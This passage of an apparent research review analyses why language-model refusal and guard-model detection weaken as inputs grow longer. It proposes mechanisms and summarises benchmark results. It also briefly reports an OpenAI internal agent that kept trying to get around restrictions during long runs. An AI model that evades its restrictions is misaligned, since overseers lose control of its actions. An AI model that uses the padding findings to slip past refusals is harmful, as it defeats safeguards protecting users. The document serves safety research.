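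*Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for reasoning skills that models learned by fine-tuning on inputs of limited length. With YaRN, one score fell from 89.1 at the fine-tuning length to 44.1 at the longest length tested. With positions randomized during training, the score fell less, from 96.0 to 68.8, which suggests that exposure to a wider range of positions helps a learned skill carry over. But in the paper's framing, fine-tuning also extends the context window, so lengths beyond the fine-tuning data are new to the whole model. None of these experiments measured refusal or distinguished distances new to a model from distances new only to its safety training.

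## How length could reach the refusal signal

Unfamiliar positions, competing tokens and a distant request could each weaken refusal, and each would change a model's activations differently. The short formulas below illustrate these differences, but they leave out most of what a transformer does, and many of the numbers are invented.

### Positional shift

Take the activation at the last token of an input of $N$ tokens, where the model is about to answer. Split it, as Dong and colleagues do, into a positional vector $p_N$ and a semantic vector $c_N$. The refusal component then has two parts:

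$$\hat{r}^{\top} x_N = \hat{r}^{\top} p_N + \hat{r}^{\top} c_N$$

The second term contains all the information the model has extracted about the request. But if $p_N$ changes as the input grows, and is not perpendicular to $\hat{r}$, the total changes too, even though the request's meaning does not. Suppose a model refuses whenever the component exceeds 7, and on short prompts the component is 10 for harmful requests and 2 for harmless ones. If the positional term falls by 5, these values become 5 and −3, and the model answers both. If it rises by 6, they become 16 and 8, and the model refuses both. A positional shift could therefore make the model refuse harmless requests as easily as it could make it answer harmful ones.

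The refusal direction $\hat{r}$ is usually found by subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean at the same position. This cancels the positional vector, which both means contain, but the resulting direction can still lie at any angle to that vector. The positional vector therefore shifts the reading as any overlapping feature would, except that it is present in every text. The shift equals the vector's length times the cosine of its angle to $\hat{r}$.

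*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2023) compared the part of an activation that depends on position with the part that depends on the text. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2, depending on the texts. Song and Zhong describe the two parts as nearly orthogonal, which is fair for GPT-2 but generous for Llama 2, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But the positional part is much smaller in Llama 2, at 7 to 21% of the size of the (centred) activations, against roughly 80% in GPT-2. Multiplying the average similarity by the average relative size gives a crude estimate that, in both models, position contributes 2 to 4% of an activation's size along a typical content direction. That could matter if the refusal component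 is only a small part of the activation. Song and Zhong did not measure the refusal direction, whose angle to the positional vectors could be quite different.

They also found that positional vectors trace a smooth curve through a space of about ten dimensions. Because the vectors change from position to position even on inputs of ordinary length, the refusal component could drift well inside the trained window, without exploding attention scores or a lost attention sink. This would only require safety training to have set the refusal threshold at early positions.

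However, a drifting positional vector doesn't prove that unfamiliar positions are the cause. $p_N$ is an average, so it includes anything that long texts have in common. If attention spreads more thinly in all of them, $p_N$ will include some of that effect.

### Offset, shrinkage and rotation

The example above is an offset, in which the readings for harmful and harmless requests move together and the separation between them remains. The separation could also shrink, or keep its size but rotate away from $\hat{r}$. The table continues the example with a threshold of 7. The last column gives the separation a researcher would find by computing a new refusal direction from inputs of the new length.

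| Change | Harmful | Harmless | Separation along the old direction | Separation along a new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (short prompt) | 10 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Offset of −5 | 5 | −3 | 8 | 8 |
| Shrinkage by half | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Rotation by 60 degrees | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

In all three cases, the harmful reading falls below the threshold, to nearly the same value. An experiment that measures only harmful inputs along the old direction therefore can't distinguish the cases. Measuring harmless inputs of the same length reveals the offset, and measuring along a new direction distinguishes rotation from shrinkage. After a rotation, though, the information may be present in a form that the model's later layers don't use, so a researcher could find it even while the model continued to answer harmful requests.

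Each layer also rescales the activation to a standard size before using it. If a long input adds a large vector perpendicular to $\hat{r}$, the refusal component in the residual stream stays the same, but rescaling shrinks the component that the layer receives.

### Dilution

Suppose that an attention head at the end of the input gives each of $m$ request tokens $k$ times as much weight as a filler token. With $n$ filler tokens, the request's share of the attention is

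$$a = \frac{mk}{mk + n}.$$

For a request of 20 tokens and $k = 50$, the share is 50% at 1,000 filler tokens, 9% at 10,000 and about 1% at 100,000. The share falls below a given level $a$ once $n$ exceeds $mk(1-a)/a$, so doubling $k$ doubles that length. In the example, the share drops below 10% after 9,000 filler tokens, or after 18,000 if $k$ is 100. Training that strengthened attention to harmful requests by a fixed factor would therefore delay the drop to longer contexts but not prevent it.

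To see what this does to refusal, let $u$ be the amount that full attention to the request would add to the refusal component, and $f$ the amount that full attention to the filler would add. The head contributes

$$a\,u + (1-a)\,f.$$

The difference between the readings for a harmful and a harmless request is then $a(u_{\text{harmful}} - u_{\text{harmless}})$, which shrinks in proportion to the share $a$. Both readings also move towards $f$, whose value depends on the filler, so dilution can shift both readings as well as shrink the difference between them.

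Dilution may do no harm if the filler adds nothing along any direction that matters. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) makes this point about a simple memory task, where normalization can restore the size of what is left once the model projects out the irrelevant tokens. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) applies normalization directly to the attention output for this purpose. In Llama and many similar models, however, the attention output joins the residual stream before any normalization. The rest of the stream doesn't shrink with the attention output, so later rescaling can't fully restore the signal.

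The attention sink changes the shape of the decline. If the first token has the weight of 5,000 filler tokens, the denominator becomes $mk + n + 5{,}000$. The request gets 17% of the attention with no filler, 14% with 1,000 filler tokens and 0.9% with 100,000. Such a head would look stable over roughly the first thousand tokens and then decline, although nothing special happens at the length where the decline becomes visible.

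#### How sharp real heads are

Some dilution of attention is unavoidable when the input is long enough. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if a head's scores all lie within a range of width $\delta$, no token can receive more than $e^{\delta}/n$ of the attention among $n$ tokens. They also proved that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, one such range holds for inputs of any length. They then trained a single head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. It attended sharply to the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread towards uniform on larger sets.

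The length at which this starts to matter depends on $\delta$, so the proof alone doesn't determine it. Veličković and colleagues measured an average range of 5.7 in Gemma 2B on about 4,000 tokens of code, with individual heads between 2.3 and 14.8. A range of 5.7 means that the highest-scoring token gets about 300 times the weight of the lowest, so $k = 50$ over an average filler token is plausible for an ordinary head. For the widest range the ratio is about 2.6 million, and if a head weighted the request over filler by anything close to that, 100,000 filler tokens would barely reduce its attention to the request. The average head is therefore a poor guide to the effect on refusal, which depends on the sharpness of the few heads that carry it, such as the eight that Arditi and colleagues found in Qwen 1.8B Chat.

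The formula also treats all filler tokens alike, and a retrieval experiment suggests this is its worst simplification. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked Qwen2.5-1.5B for the code. With neutral filler, such as random words or one repeated sentence, the model answered correctly at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with similar sentences about other codes, some of them giving a different code for the river, accuracy fell to 11–21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

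Liu also measured the share of attention that the correct sentence received in the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. Across five models and over 126,000 trials of up to 2,048 tokens, this share explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how badly the model did, while the logarithm of length explained 2 to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, performance hardly dropped until the share fell to about 35%, then dropped steeply. If that threshold also holds for neutral filler, $mk$ in those heads must be at least 17,600, far above the 1,000 in the example. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the correlation does not show that low attention causes failure.

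A more realistic $n$ would therefore weight each filler token by how strongly it competes. For refusal, the strongest competitors might be other instructions and questions, so a novel might dilute the signal much less than a chat log of the same length. This assumes that the heads that carry refusal attend to requests in roughly the way Liu's heads attend to codes, which is far from certain.

### Sharpening attention as inputs grow

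If dilution is the problem, multiplying all attention scores by a factor $\beta$ should help, because it turns $k$ into $k^{\beta}$. To hold the request's share at 50%, the formula requires

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(n/m)}{\ln k}.$$

In the running example, the required factor is 1 at 1,000 filler tokens and about 2.2 at 100,000. A constant factor is not enough because the required factor grows with the logarithm of $n$.

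Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, derived a logarithmic rule from a simplified model in which all pairs of tokens have the same similarity, $\rho$. They set $\beta = \gamma \log n$ and found a sharp transition at $\gamma = 1/(1-\rho)$. Below this value, attention spreads evenly over all tokens as the input grows, while above it each token attends only to itself and no information moves between tokens. Too much sharpening could therefore keep information about the request from reaching the end of the prompt, as could too little.

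Other theories recommend $\sqrt{\log n}$, and YaRN's factor amounts to $(\log n)^2$. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting competitors. Let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose scores lie within $t$ of the highest score. The right scale for $\beta$ is the largest value of

$$\frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

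over all $t > 0$. If every filler token scores the same distance below a single request token, as in the dilution formula, this comes to roughly $\log n / \log k$. If many tokens score close to the top, attention needs more sharpening.

They also found no universal rule in their experiments. They varied the exponent of $\log n$ in Qwen-7B-Chat on inputs longer than its training length of 8,192 tokens, and the model predicted text best with an exponent between 2 and 2.5, though Qwen's own method uses 1. When a small GPT-2 model learned its own factor for each position, an exponent of 0.4 or 0.5 fit best. The heads that carry refusal may need yet another exponent, and one chosen for text prediction could leave their attention too diffuse or too sharp.

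Sharpening helps models find information in long texts. *SWAN-GPT* (2025) describes a model whose global attention layers have no position encoding. A length-dependent factor raised its score for finding a hidden fact from 0.171 to 0.957 at 8,000 tokens and from 0.005 to 0.907 at 16,000. On a similar task in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant factor of 1.5 improved performance on long inputs somewhat, while a factor that grew with the logarithm of position improved it much more. In the dilution formula, a constant factor of 1.5 raises $k$ from 50 to about 350, so the same decline occurs at about seven times the length.

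Sharpening also changes the positional vectors, so such improvements may not be due to reduced dilution. When Dong and colleagues multiplied the attention scores in their full-attention variant without position encoding, the positional vectors stretched, so that positions past the trained window came to resemble those inside it. Multiplying only the scores for the first few tokens had a comparable effect, although this did not directly favour relevant text over filler. If sharpening restored refusal, either reduced dilution or the change in positional vectors might explain it.

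### Request distance

The placement of the filler determines how far RoPE's pairs turn between the request and the answer. With a base of 500,000 and 50,000 tokens of filler before the request, pair 45 turns by less than a fifth of a degree if the request is 30 tokens from the answer, as it would in a short prompt. If the filler comes after the request, the same pair turns by 282 degrees.

The two arrangements have the same total length, the same final position and the same number of competing tokens. A change in the positional vector at the end of the input, or dilution there, should therefore weaken refusal about equally in both. If the cause is the request's distance from the end, refusal should weaken only when the filler comes last.

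Tokens attend only to what comes before them, so filler placed after a request cannot alter the activations at the request. Any representation of harm the model forms there is the same as in a short prompt with the same opening, and any loss of the refusal signal must occur at later tokens. Filler placed before the request can interfere with that representation, because the request's tokens attend to the filler. Measuring activations both at the end of the request and at the end of the prompt would show where the signal was lost.

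Experiments on ordinary tasks suggest that distance matters but is not the only factor. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, padded mathematics, coding and general-knowledge problems with whitespace. When they put up to 30,000 whitespace tokens before the whole problem, so that its parts stayed together, accuracy still fell by as much as 20% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. But whitespace may itself lower accuracy. In Liu's tests on general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of whitespace.

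Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, compared the two placements in agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). They added random tokens before or after the description of a harmful task. As padding grew, the ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to complete the task declined more slowly when the padding came first. The researchers suggest that putting the padding first keeps the instructions close to their execution, as in most training examples. This result concerns competence rather than refusal, and the two models' refusal rates moved in opposite directions as padding grew.

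### Tests that could separate the explanations

A researcher can test for positional shift by changing the position numbers while leaving the text alone. In a RoPE model, the change has to stretch or compress the distances between tokens, because adding the same constant to every position number has no effect.

Du and colleagues hid the filler from attention while the position numbers kept counting through it. The models could attend only to the problem, with a gap in the numbering, yet accuracy fell by at least 7.9% on every task at 30,000 hidden tokens. The researchers concluded that length alone hurts performance. Liu repeated the procedure and added a comparison with visible filler. On the retrieval task, hiding 32,000 tokens of neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it. Models are not trained on inputs with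 long gaps in the numbering. If refusal fell under this test, that would show that such gaps reduce refusal, but not that long documents reduce it for the same reason.

Compressing the distances avoids the empty gap. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* describes STRING, a method that replaces large, rarely trained distances with smaller ones when the model runs. In a simplified nine-token example, distances from the last token normally run from 8 down to 0. STRING drops the three largest and reuses smaller ones for the earlier tokens, giving 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0. A further adjustment keeps distant tokens from being treated as immediate neighbours. Without additional training, STRING raised scores for finding several hidden numbers by an average of 18 points across seven open models, within their trained windows. It could also bring a distant request within the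 distances that safety training covered, while leaving the number of competing tokens unchanged.

Researchers who compute a new refusal direction at each length need to control for content. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers. They then replayed conversations in which a model came to claim consciousness or divinity. On questions related to the conversation, the direction came to classify false answers as true and vice versa. It still classified answers to generic science questions correctly, so the number of preceding tokens can't explain the reversal. A refusal direction could reverse in the same way if the filler put the model into a different role. Researchers should therefore compare several kinds of filler at each length,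 and compare directions computed from separate halves of the data to see how much they differ by chance.

The causes can also combine. The scattering of queries and keys that Wertheimer and colleagues observed past the training length lets irrelevant tokens score higher, which amounts to a smaller $k$. An unfamiliar distance would then cause dilution, so sharpening attention might help even though the original cause was positional. The table gives the prediction for each cause acting alone and assumes that refusal has already fallen on a long input, unless otherwise noted in the test.

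| Test | Positional shift at the end of the input | Dilution | Request distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the filler from after the request to before it | Refusal stays low | Refusal stays low | Refusal recovers |
| Compress the position numbers, same text | Refusal recovers | Little change | Refusal recovers |
| Stretch the position numbers of a short prompt | Refusal falls | No change | Refusal falls |
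| Multiply attention scores by a constant | Little change, unless the positional vectors change too | The fall begins at a greater length | Partial recovery if the heads still favour the request |
| Multiply them by a factor that grows with length | Little change, with the same exception | Refusal recovers at all lengths if the factor suits the heads | Partial recovery, on the same condition |
| Compute a new refusal direction at each length | Harmful and harmless readings move together, or the direction rotates | Separation shrinks along a similar direction | Separation shrinks, mainly when the filler comes last |

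## Tests of refusal at controlled lengths

Most tests of safety on long inputs record only the model's answer. Researchers can use these answers to find at what length refusal starts to weaken and whether the subject of the added text matters, but not whether the refusal signal shifted, shrank or rotated. Some tests count refusals, while others count answers that a judging model rates as safe. An answer can be safe only because the model lost track of the request.

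### Harmful instructions about a document

Yida Lu and colleagues built the benchmark *LongSafety* from web documents that crowd workers found by searching for keywords such as fraud or self-harm. For each document, the workers wrote three instructions that might draw an unsafe answer, and the researchers kept the one most likely to do so. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, with documents averaging 5,424 words, or roughly 7,000 tokens. The researchers tested 16 models on each instruction alone, with the document after it, and with the document before it. Three copies of GPT-4o mini judged the answers. One analysed the risk in the instruction, another summarized the document, and the third gave the verdict. On 500 answers that people had labelled, the verdict matched the label 92% of the time.

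A case with a document counts as safe only if the model answers safely in both orders, while a case without one needs just one safe answer. A model that answered safely 80% of the time in every condition would therefore score 80% without documents but only 64% with them, if its failures in the two orders were unrelated.

The long score $S$ still puts limits on the safety rate in a single order. If the model is equally safe in both orders, its rate in each is $S$ when it fails on exactly the same cases in both, and $\sqrt{S}$ when its failures are independent. The true rate probably lies between these values, since an instruction that draws an unsafe answer in one order is likely to do so in the other. The last column of the table gives this range.

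| Model | Safe, instruction alone (%) | Safe in both orders, with document (%) | Implied rate in one order (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0 | 76.8 | 77–88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9 | 77.7 | 78–88 |
| GPT-4o | 73.7 | 40.4 | 40–64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 55.6 | 25.9 | 26–51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6 | 19.1 | 19–44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 13.4 | 13–37 |

Llama-3.1-8B has the largest fall of the 16, from 74.2% to 13.4%. The scoring rule can't explain this fall, because even the top of the implied range is only half the rate without a document. But the rule could account for most of the fall for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B.

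The document also changes what some instructions ask for. In 361 cases the task is to summarize or rewrite something, such as rewriting an article to claim that all wars are just. Without the article, the model may give a safe answer only because it has nothing to rewrite. However, safety fell in every type of task, including question answering, where this problem should be smaller.

### A drop within 500 words

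A separate experiment on 400 of the cases tested each instruction in four forms: alone, with random words, with a document from a different safety category, and with its own document. The last three inputs were the same length. All four models tested, from the GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 families, were least safe when the instruction came with its own document, and random words had about the same effect as a document from a different category. The type of text made much less difference to the Llama models than to the GPT-4o models.

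To vary length, the researchers took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words and split the documents into 100-word paragraphs. GPT-4o mini scored each paragraph for relevance to the case's keyword, and the researchers built shorter documents from the highest-scoring ones. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the documents grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much less safe with a 500-word document than with none, but longer documents barely changed their safety.

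Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to have caused a drop at 500 words, or about 650 tokens. OpenAI does not publish the lengths of its safety data, but Llama 3's post-training examples, though mostly short, are longer than that on average, and GPT-4o's safety training probably included examples about as long. If unfamiliar positions were the cause, the models should have stayed safe at short lengths and failed at longer ones, but GPT-4o did the reverse.

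Dilution and request distance don't fit GPT-4o's results much better, because both keep growing after 500 words. In the earlier dilution example, the request's share of attention falls from 61% at 650 filler tokens to 9% at 10,000, so a decline in refusal caused by dilution ought to continue over that range. *LongSafety* attributes the early drop to content, since the 500-word version contains the paragraphs most closely related to the harmful subject. The scoring rule may also contribute. If the length test uses the benchmark's usual score, it requires two safe answers once the first paragraph is added, which produces a sudden drop there whatever the text contains.

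The steady decline in the Llama models is better evidence for an effect of length. It occurs within roughly 11,000 tokens, which is far inside their 128K trained window but possibly beyond the lengths at which Meta trained them to refuse. Positional shift, dilution and request distance could all produce it. So could content, because the longer documents contain more total material on the harmful subject, even though the added paragraphs are less relevant on average.

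Separate scores for the two orders would help test request distance, but the published scores combine them. The researchers describe one case with Claude 3.5 Haiku and one with Llama-3.1-70B in which the model followed a harmful instruction placed before the document but answered safely when the same instruction came after it. They suggest that the thousands of tokens in between distracted the model. An effect of request distance would produce this pattern, but the researchers chose these two examples as illustrations.

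Adding a safety prompt recovered much of the loss. Llama-3.1-8B's long-context score rose from 13.4% to 60.2% with the weaker of two such prompts and to 84.4% with the stronger. GPT-4o's rose from 40.4% to 87.4% and 95.2%. So in most of these cases the models could still find the instruction and recognize it as harmful, but didn't act on that without the added prompt. This would fit a model that represents harm at the request but doesn't turn it into refusal at the end of the input. However, the benchmark contains only harmful instructions, so it doesn't test whether the safety prompts also made the models refuse harmless ones.

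### Stated and inferred aims in long books

The models in *LongSafety* date from 2024 or earlier. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer. They took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list from 2023, and placed them in unrelated text from books, at total lengths of up to 64,000 tokens. In one condition, the request appears word for word. In the other three, no single passage states the harmful aim, so the model has to infer it. The table gives the percentage of safe answers, averaged over those three conditions.

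| Model | Stated: no filler | Stated: 16K | Stated: 64K | Inferred: no filler | Inferred: 16K | Inferred: 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 100 | 96 | 95 | 55 | 43 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 72 | 55 | 27 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 100 | 99 | 98 | 91 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 71 | 78 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 74 | 71 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 44 | 64 | 60 |

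Length made little difference to how most models handled stated requests. At 64,000 tokens, 11 of the 15 models still gave safe answers to at least 96% of them. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the average. It seems that surrounding a stated request with long harmless text need not weaken refusal much, at least up to this length.

The safety scores can overstate how often a model refuses. A judging model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it fulfilled the harmful request, and only a 5 counted as unsafe. Partial help therefore counted as safe, and so did an answer from a model that never found the request. Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-oss-20b harmless requests in the same format. It handled 95% correctly without filler but only 75% at 64,000 tokens. Its 99% safety score on harmful requests at that length may therefore include some requests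 that it missed.

Blunt, well-known requests are also an insensitive test. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component exceeds 7, as in the earlier example, and a blunt request produces a reading of 20. A long input could halve the reading without changing the answer, so the refusal rate can stay near 100% while the signal weakens considerably. Requests whose aim must be inferred, which many models fail to refuse even without filler, probably produce readings closer to the threshold, where a small loss would change more answers.

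Safety on inferred aims fell further on average, from 55% without filler to 42% at 64,000 tokens, but nearly all of the fall occurred by 16,000 tokens. Under the simple dilution formula, the request's share of attention would drop by almost another three quarters between 16,000 and 64,000 tokens, so something else must explain why safety levelled off. As the text grew, GPT-oss-120b became much less safe, Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed and Qwen3-Next became safer. Some of Qwen3-Next's gain could come from failing to work out the aim, since that also counts as safe.

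The effect of length depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. With GPT-oss-120b set to low effort, safety on inferred aims fell from 72% without filler to 12% at 64,000 tokens. At high effort, it fell from 92% to 63%. This may be because a model that reasons at length restates the aim in its own words, which puts a copy of it near the answer. If so, request distance in the original input would matter less for models that reason, and tests on ordinary chat models would overstate the problem. Fu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they did move the relevant passages around within the input and found little sign that models overlook passages in the middle, a common weakness in long-context retrieval.

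### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of filler

Hadeliya and colleagues tested longer contexts using AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives models harmful and harmless tasks to carry out with simulated tools, such as a search engine or a social media account. Its public test set has 44 harmful tasks in four versions each. They chose the version with the most guidance, so that a failure would be more likely to come from the filler than from the difficulty of the task, and repeated each test with at least three random seeds.

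The tests added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler before or after the task description. The filler was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia and textbook material related to the category of harm, or descriptions of other tasks. The refusal rates below are for random tokens placed after the task description.

| Model | Advertised window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
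|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | From about 5% to nearly 40% at 200K | From 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | From about 80% to 10% or 40% at 200K | To zero at 200K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Slightly lower up to 50K, then a jump near the limit | Down by about 10 points |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Very high throughout | Stable up to 10K, the longest tested |

The paper's abstract gives Grok's refusal rate as about 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes a rate half the original 80%, which would be about 40%. Refusals fell substantially either way, but Grok nearly stopped refusing only if the lower figure is correct.

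By 200,000 tokens, Grok could not complete harmless tasks either, so an absence of refusals at that length may mean only that it could no longer interpret the requests. The range between 5,000 and 50,000 tokens is more informative. Grok's refusals began to fall gradually after 5,000 tokens, but its severe collapse on harmless tasks came only between 50,000 and 100,000, so general breakdown is a poor explanation for the early part of the decline.

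The rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals is harder to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training, such as confusion, triggers many of the added refusals, and they question whether the refusal rate is a useful measure of safety at these lengths. When they extended the filler to 800,000 tokens, the refusal rate was lower than at 200,000, though performance kept getting worse.

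Some simple arithmetic suggests that confusion isn't the whole story. GPT-4.1-nano's score for completing harmful tasks fell to about a third at 200,000 tokens, while its score on harmless tasks fell by half. If the added refusals were just general incompetence under another name, both scores should have fallen by about the same factor. If refusals instead removed harmful tasks that the model would otherwise have attempted, the remaining share would be

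$$\frac{1 - 0.40}{1 - 0.05} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.32,$$

which is close to the observed third. The figures are rounded, and a model can earn partial credit before it refuses, so this is only a rough check. It does suggest that many of the added refusals were specific to harmful tasks. In that case, length made this small model more cautious about harm as well as less competent.

The opposite changes in the two models could still have a common cause, since a positional shift can either raise or lower the refusal component. The random tokens could also explain the changes, because a long block of them after a task is strange input that could look like an attack or a malfunction, and developers may have trained their models to respond to those differently.

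The comparison of filler types is relevant to dilution, though it covers task completion rather than refusal. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the filler was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens and other task descriptions. Liu's retrieval experiments showed a similar contrast between neutral text and text that competes with the target. Because the completion score falls both when a model refuses and when it fails at the task, the ranking can't show which filler weakens refusal most.

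Agents can also refuse late. Hadeliya and colleagues separated immediate refusals from those that followed at least one tool call. Late refusals were a small share of the total, but the share grew with longer inputs, especially for Grok. A late refusal counts as a refusal in the overall rate, even though the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task. An agent with a weak refusal signal at the end of the prompt may still refuse, because it can recognize the harm in a later step.

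These results have several limitations. GPT-4.1-nano judged which answers were refusals for every model except GPT-5, so it also judged its own. The researchers reached the models through commercial services, which may apply their own safety filters before or after the model runs. They used OpenAI's tokenizer to generate the random text for Grok as well, so the true lengths for Grok could differ from the stated ones. With 44 tasks, a single task changes a model's refusal rate by more than two percentage points.

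### Dilution and length in guard models

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that refusals weakened as inputs grew towards 128,000 tokens, even when the added text was harmless. However, most of their prompts also contained instructions meant to weaken refusal.

*LongGuard* (2026) describes an experiment that, unlike those above, held the harmful share of the input constant as the length grew. It tested guard models, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe before or after a chat model handles it. Across 15 test rows, the share of unsafe inputs that the guards caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between 250 and 32,000 tokens, while the share of safe inputs they labelled correctly fell by only about one point. For four of the guards, between 6.5% and 39.7% of outputs at 32,000 tokens were invalid because they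 contained no readable verdict.

The experiment compared two ways of making an input longer. With harmless filler, the unsafe passage becomes a smaller part of the whole. With repeated copies of the unsafe passage, its share does not shrink in the same way. These are the percentages of unsafe inputs caught:

| Added text | 250 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless filler | 76.0 | 25.1 | −50.9 |
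| Copies of the unsafe passage | about 85 | about 68 | about −18 |

*LongGuard* concludes that dilution is the main cause, and attributes the smaller fall with repeated copies to length itself, including possible trouble with positions. This is the clearest attempt so far to separate the two causes, but repeating the unsafe passage does more than raise the harmful share of the input. It also puts a copy near the end, which shortens the distance from the harm to the verdict, and gives the guard many chances to detect the passage. The 33-point difference between the two falls therefore combines the effects of dilution, distance and repetition.

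The remaining 18 points also can't confidently be attributed to unfamiliar positions alone. Thousands of identical passages are themselves an odd input, and some of the loss may come from guards that fail to produce a verdict in the required form. The task is different too, because guard models classify a whole text, whereas a chat model has to decide whether to carry out a particular request. A similar experiment on refusal would need to keep a copy of the request at a fixed distance from the answer while varying how much harmless text surrounds it.

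### What developers report about long conversations

In a long conversation, unlike a padded prompt, the model has written much of the text itself. Its earlier replies set a precedent for later ones, and the user's situation may change. Lampinen and colleagues replayed conversations and found that this kind of content can reverse what a direction in the activations appears to represent. A decline in refusal over a long conversation therefore can't be attributed to length alone.

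OpenAI acknowledged such a decline in *Helping people when they need it most*, an August 2025 statement about people in crisis who use ChatGPT. The company wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but gives an answer that breaks its rules after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no failure rates or conversation lengths, but it had learned of this weakness over time, outside any artificial test.

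Two months later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI described a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in longer conversations, and reported that the safety of an October version of GPT-5 held up better than before as conversations grew longer. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new GPT-5 complied with OpenAI's guidelines 91% of the time. The two sets contain different cases, so the higher figure for long conversations does not mean that they are easier.

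OpenAI reported further gains in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates. A 50% relative improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving 40% of responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

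These tests use conversations in which earlier messages change the meaning of a later request. A question that looks harmless alone may be dangerous after a user has expressed an intention to hurt someone. To answer safely, the model has to connect two distant parts of the conversation. The task is therefore closer to the inferred-aim tasks in Fu and colleagues' experiment than to a plain harmful request surrounded by filler. Progress on it could come from better reasoning about context as easily as from a refusal signal that persists in long contexts.

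System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, contain many multi-turn tests, but few that isolate length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes multi-turn jailbreak tests in which simulated attackers adapt over a conversation, and scores them by the size of the attacker's budget. It also forecasts failures in use by regenerating the last reply of past ChatGPT conversations with the new model. The forecast for harassment is about 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns. An average over ordinary traffic mostly reflects common conversation lengths, so it could stay low even if refusal failed often in the longest conversations. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5's behaviour over several turns was in line with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but both models could weaken with length by the same amount.

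The longest interactions now come from agents that work for hours or days. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI described an internal model that kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Training the model to remember them also kept it within its limits for longer.

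This observation concerns instructions about what an agent may do, rather than refusal of harmful requests, but the two may share a mechanism. A restriction given at the start of a run ends up far from the model's current action and competes with everything the model has read and written since. If training on memory helps the model follow that restriction, it probably failed before at least partly because it had trouble accessing earlier text. OpenAI published no lengths or failure rates for this result, so it is unclear whether the training removed the decline or only delayed it.

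## Measurements of refusal activations as inputs grow

Few researchers have measured the refusal signal inside a model at several input lengths. The most direct measurement comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tracked the refusal component as this reasoning grew from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens.

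### The refusal component from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens

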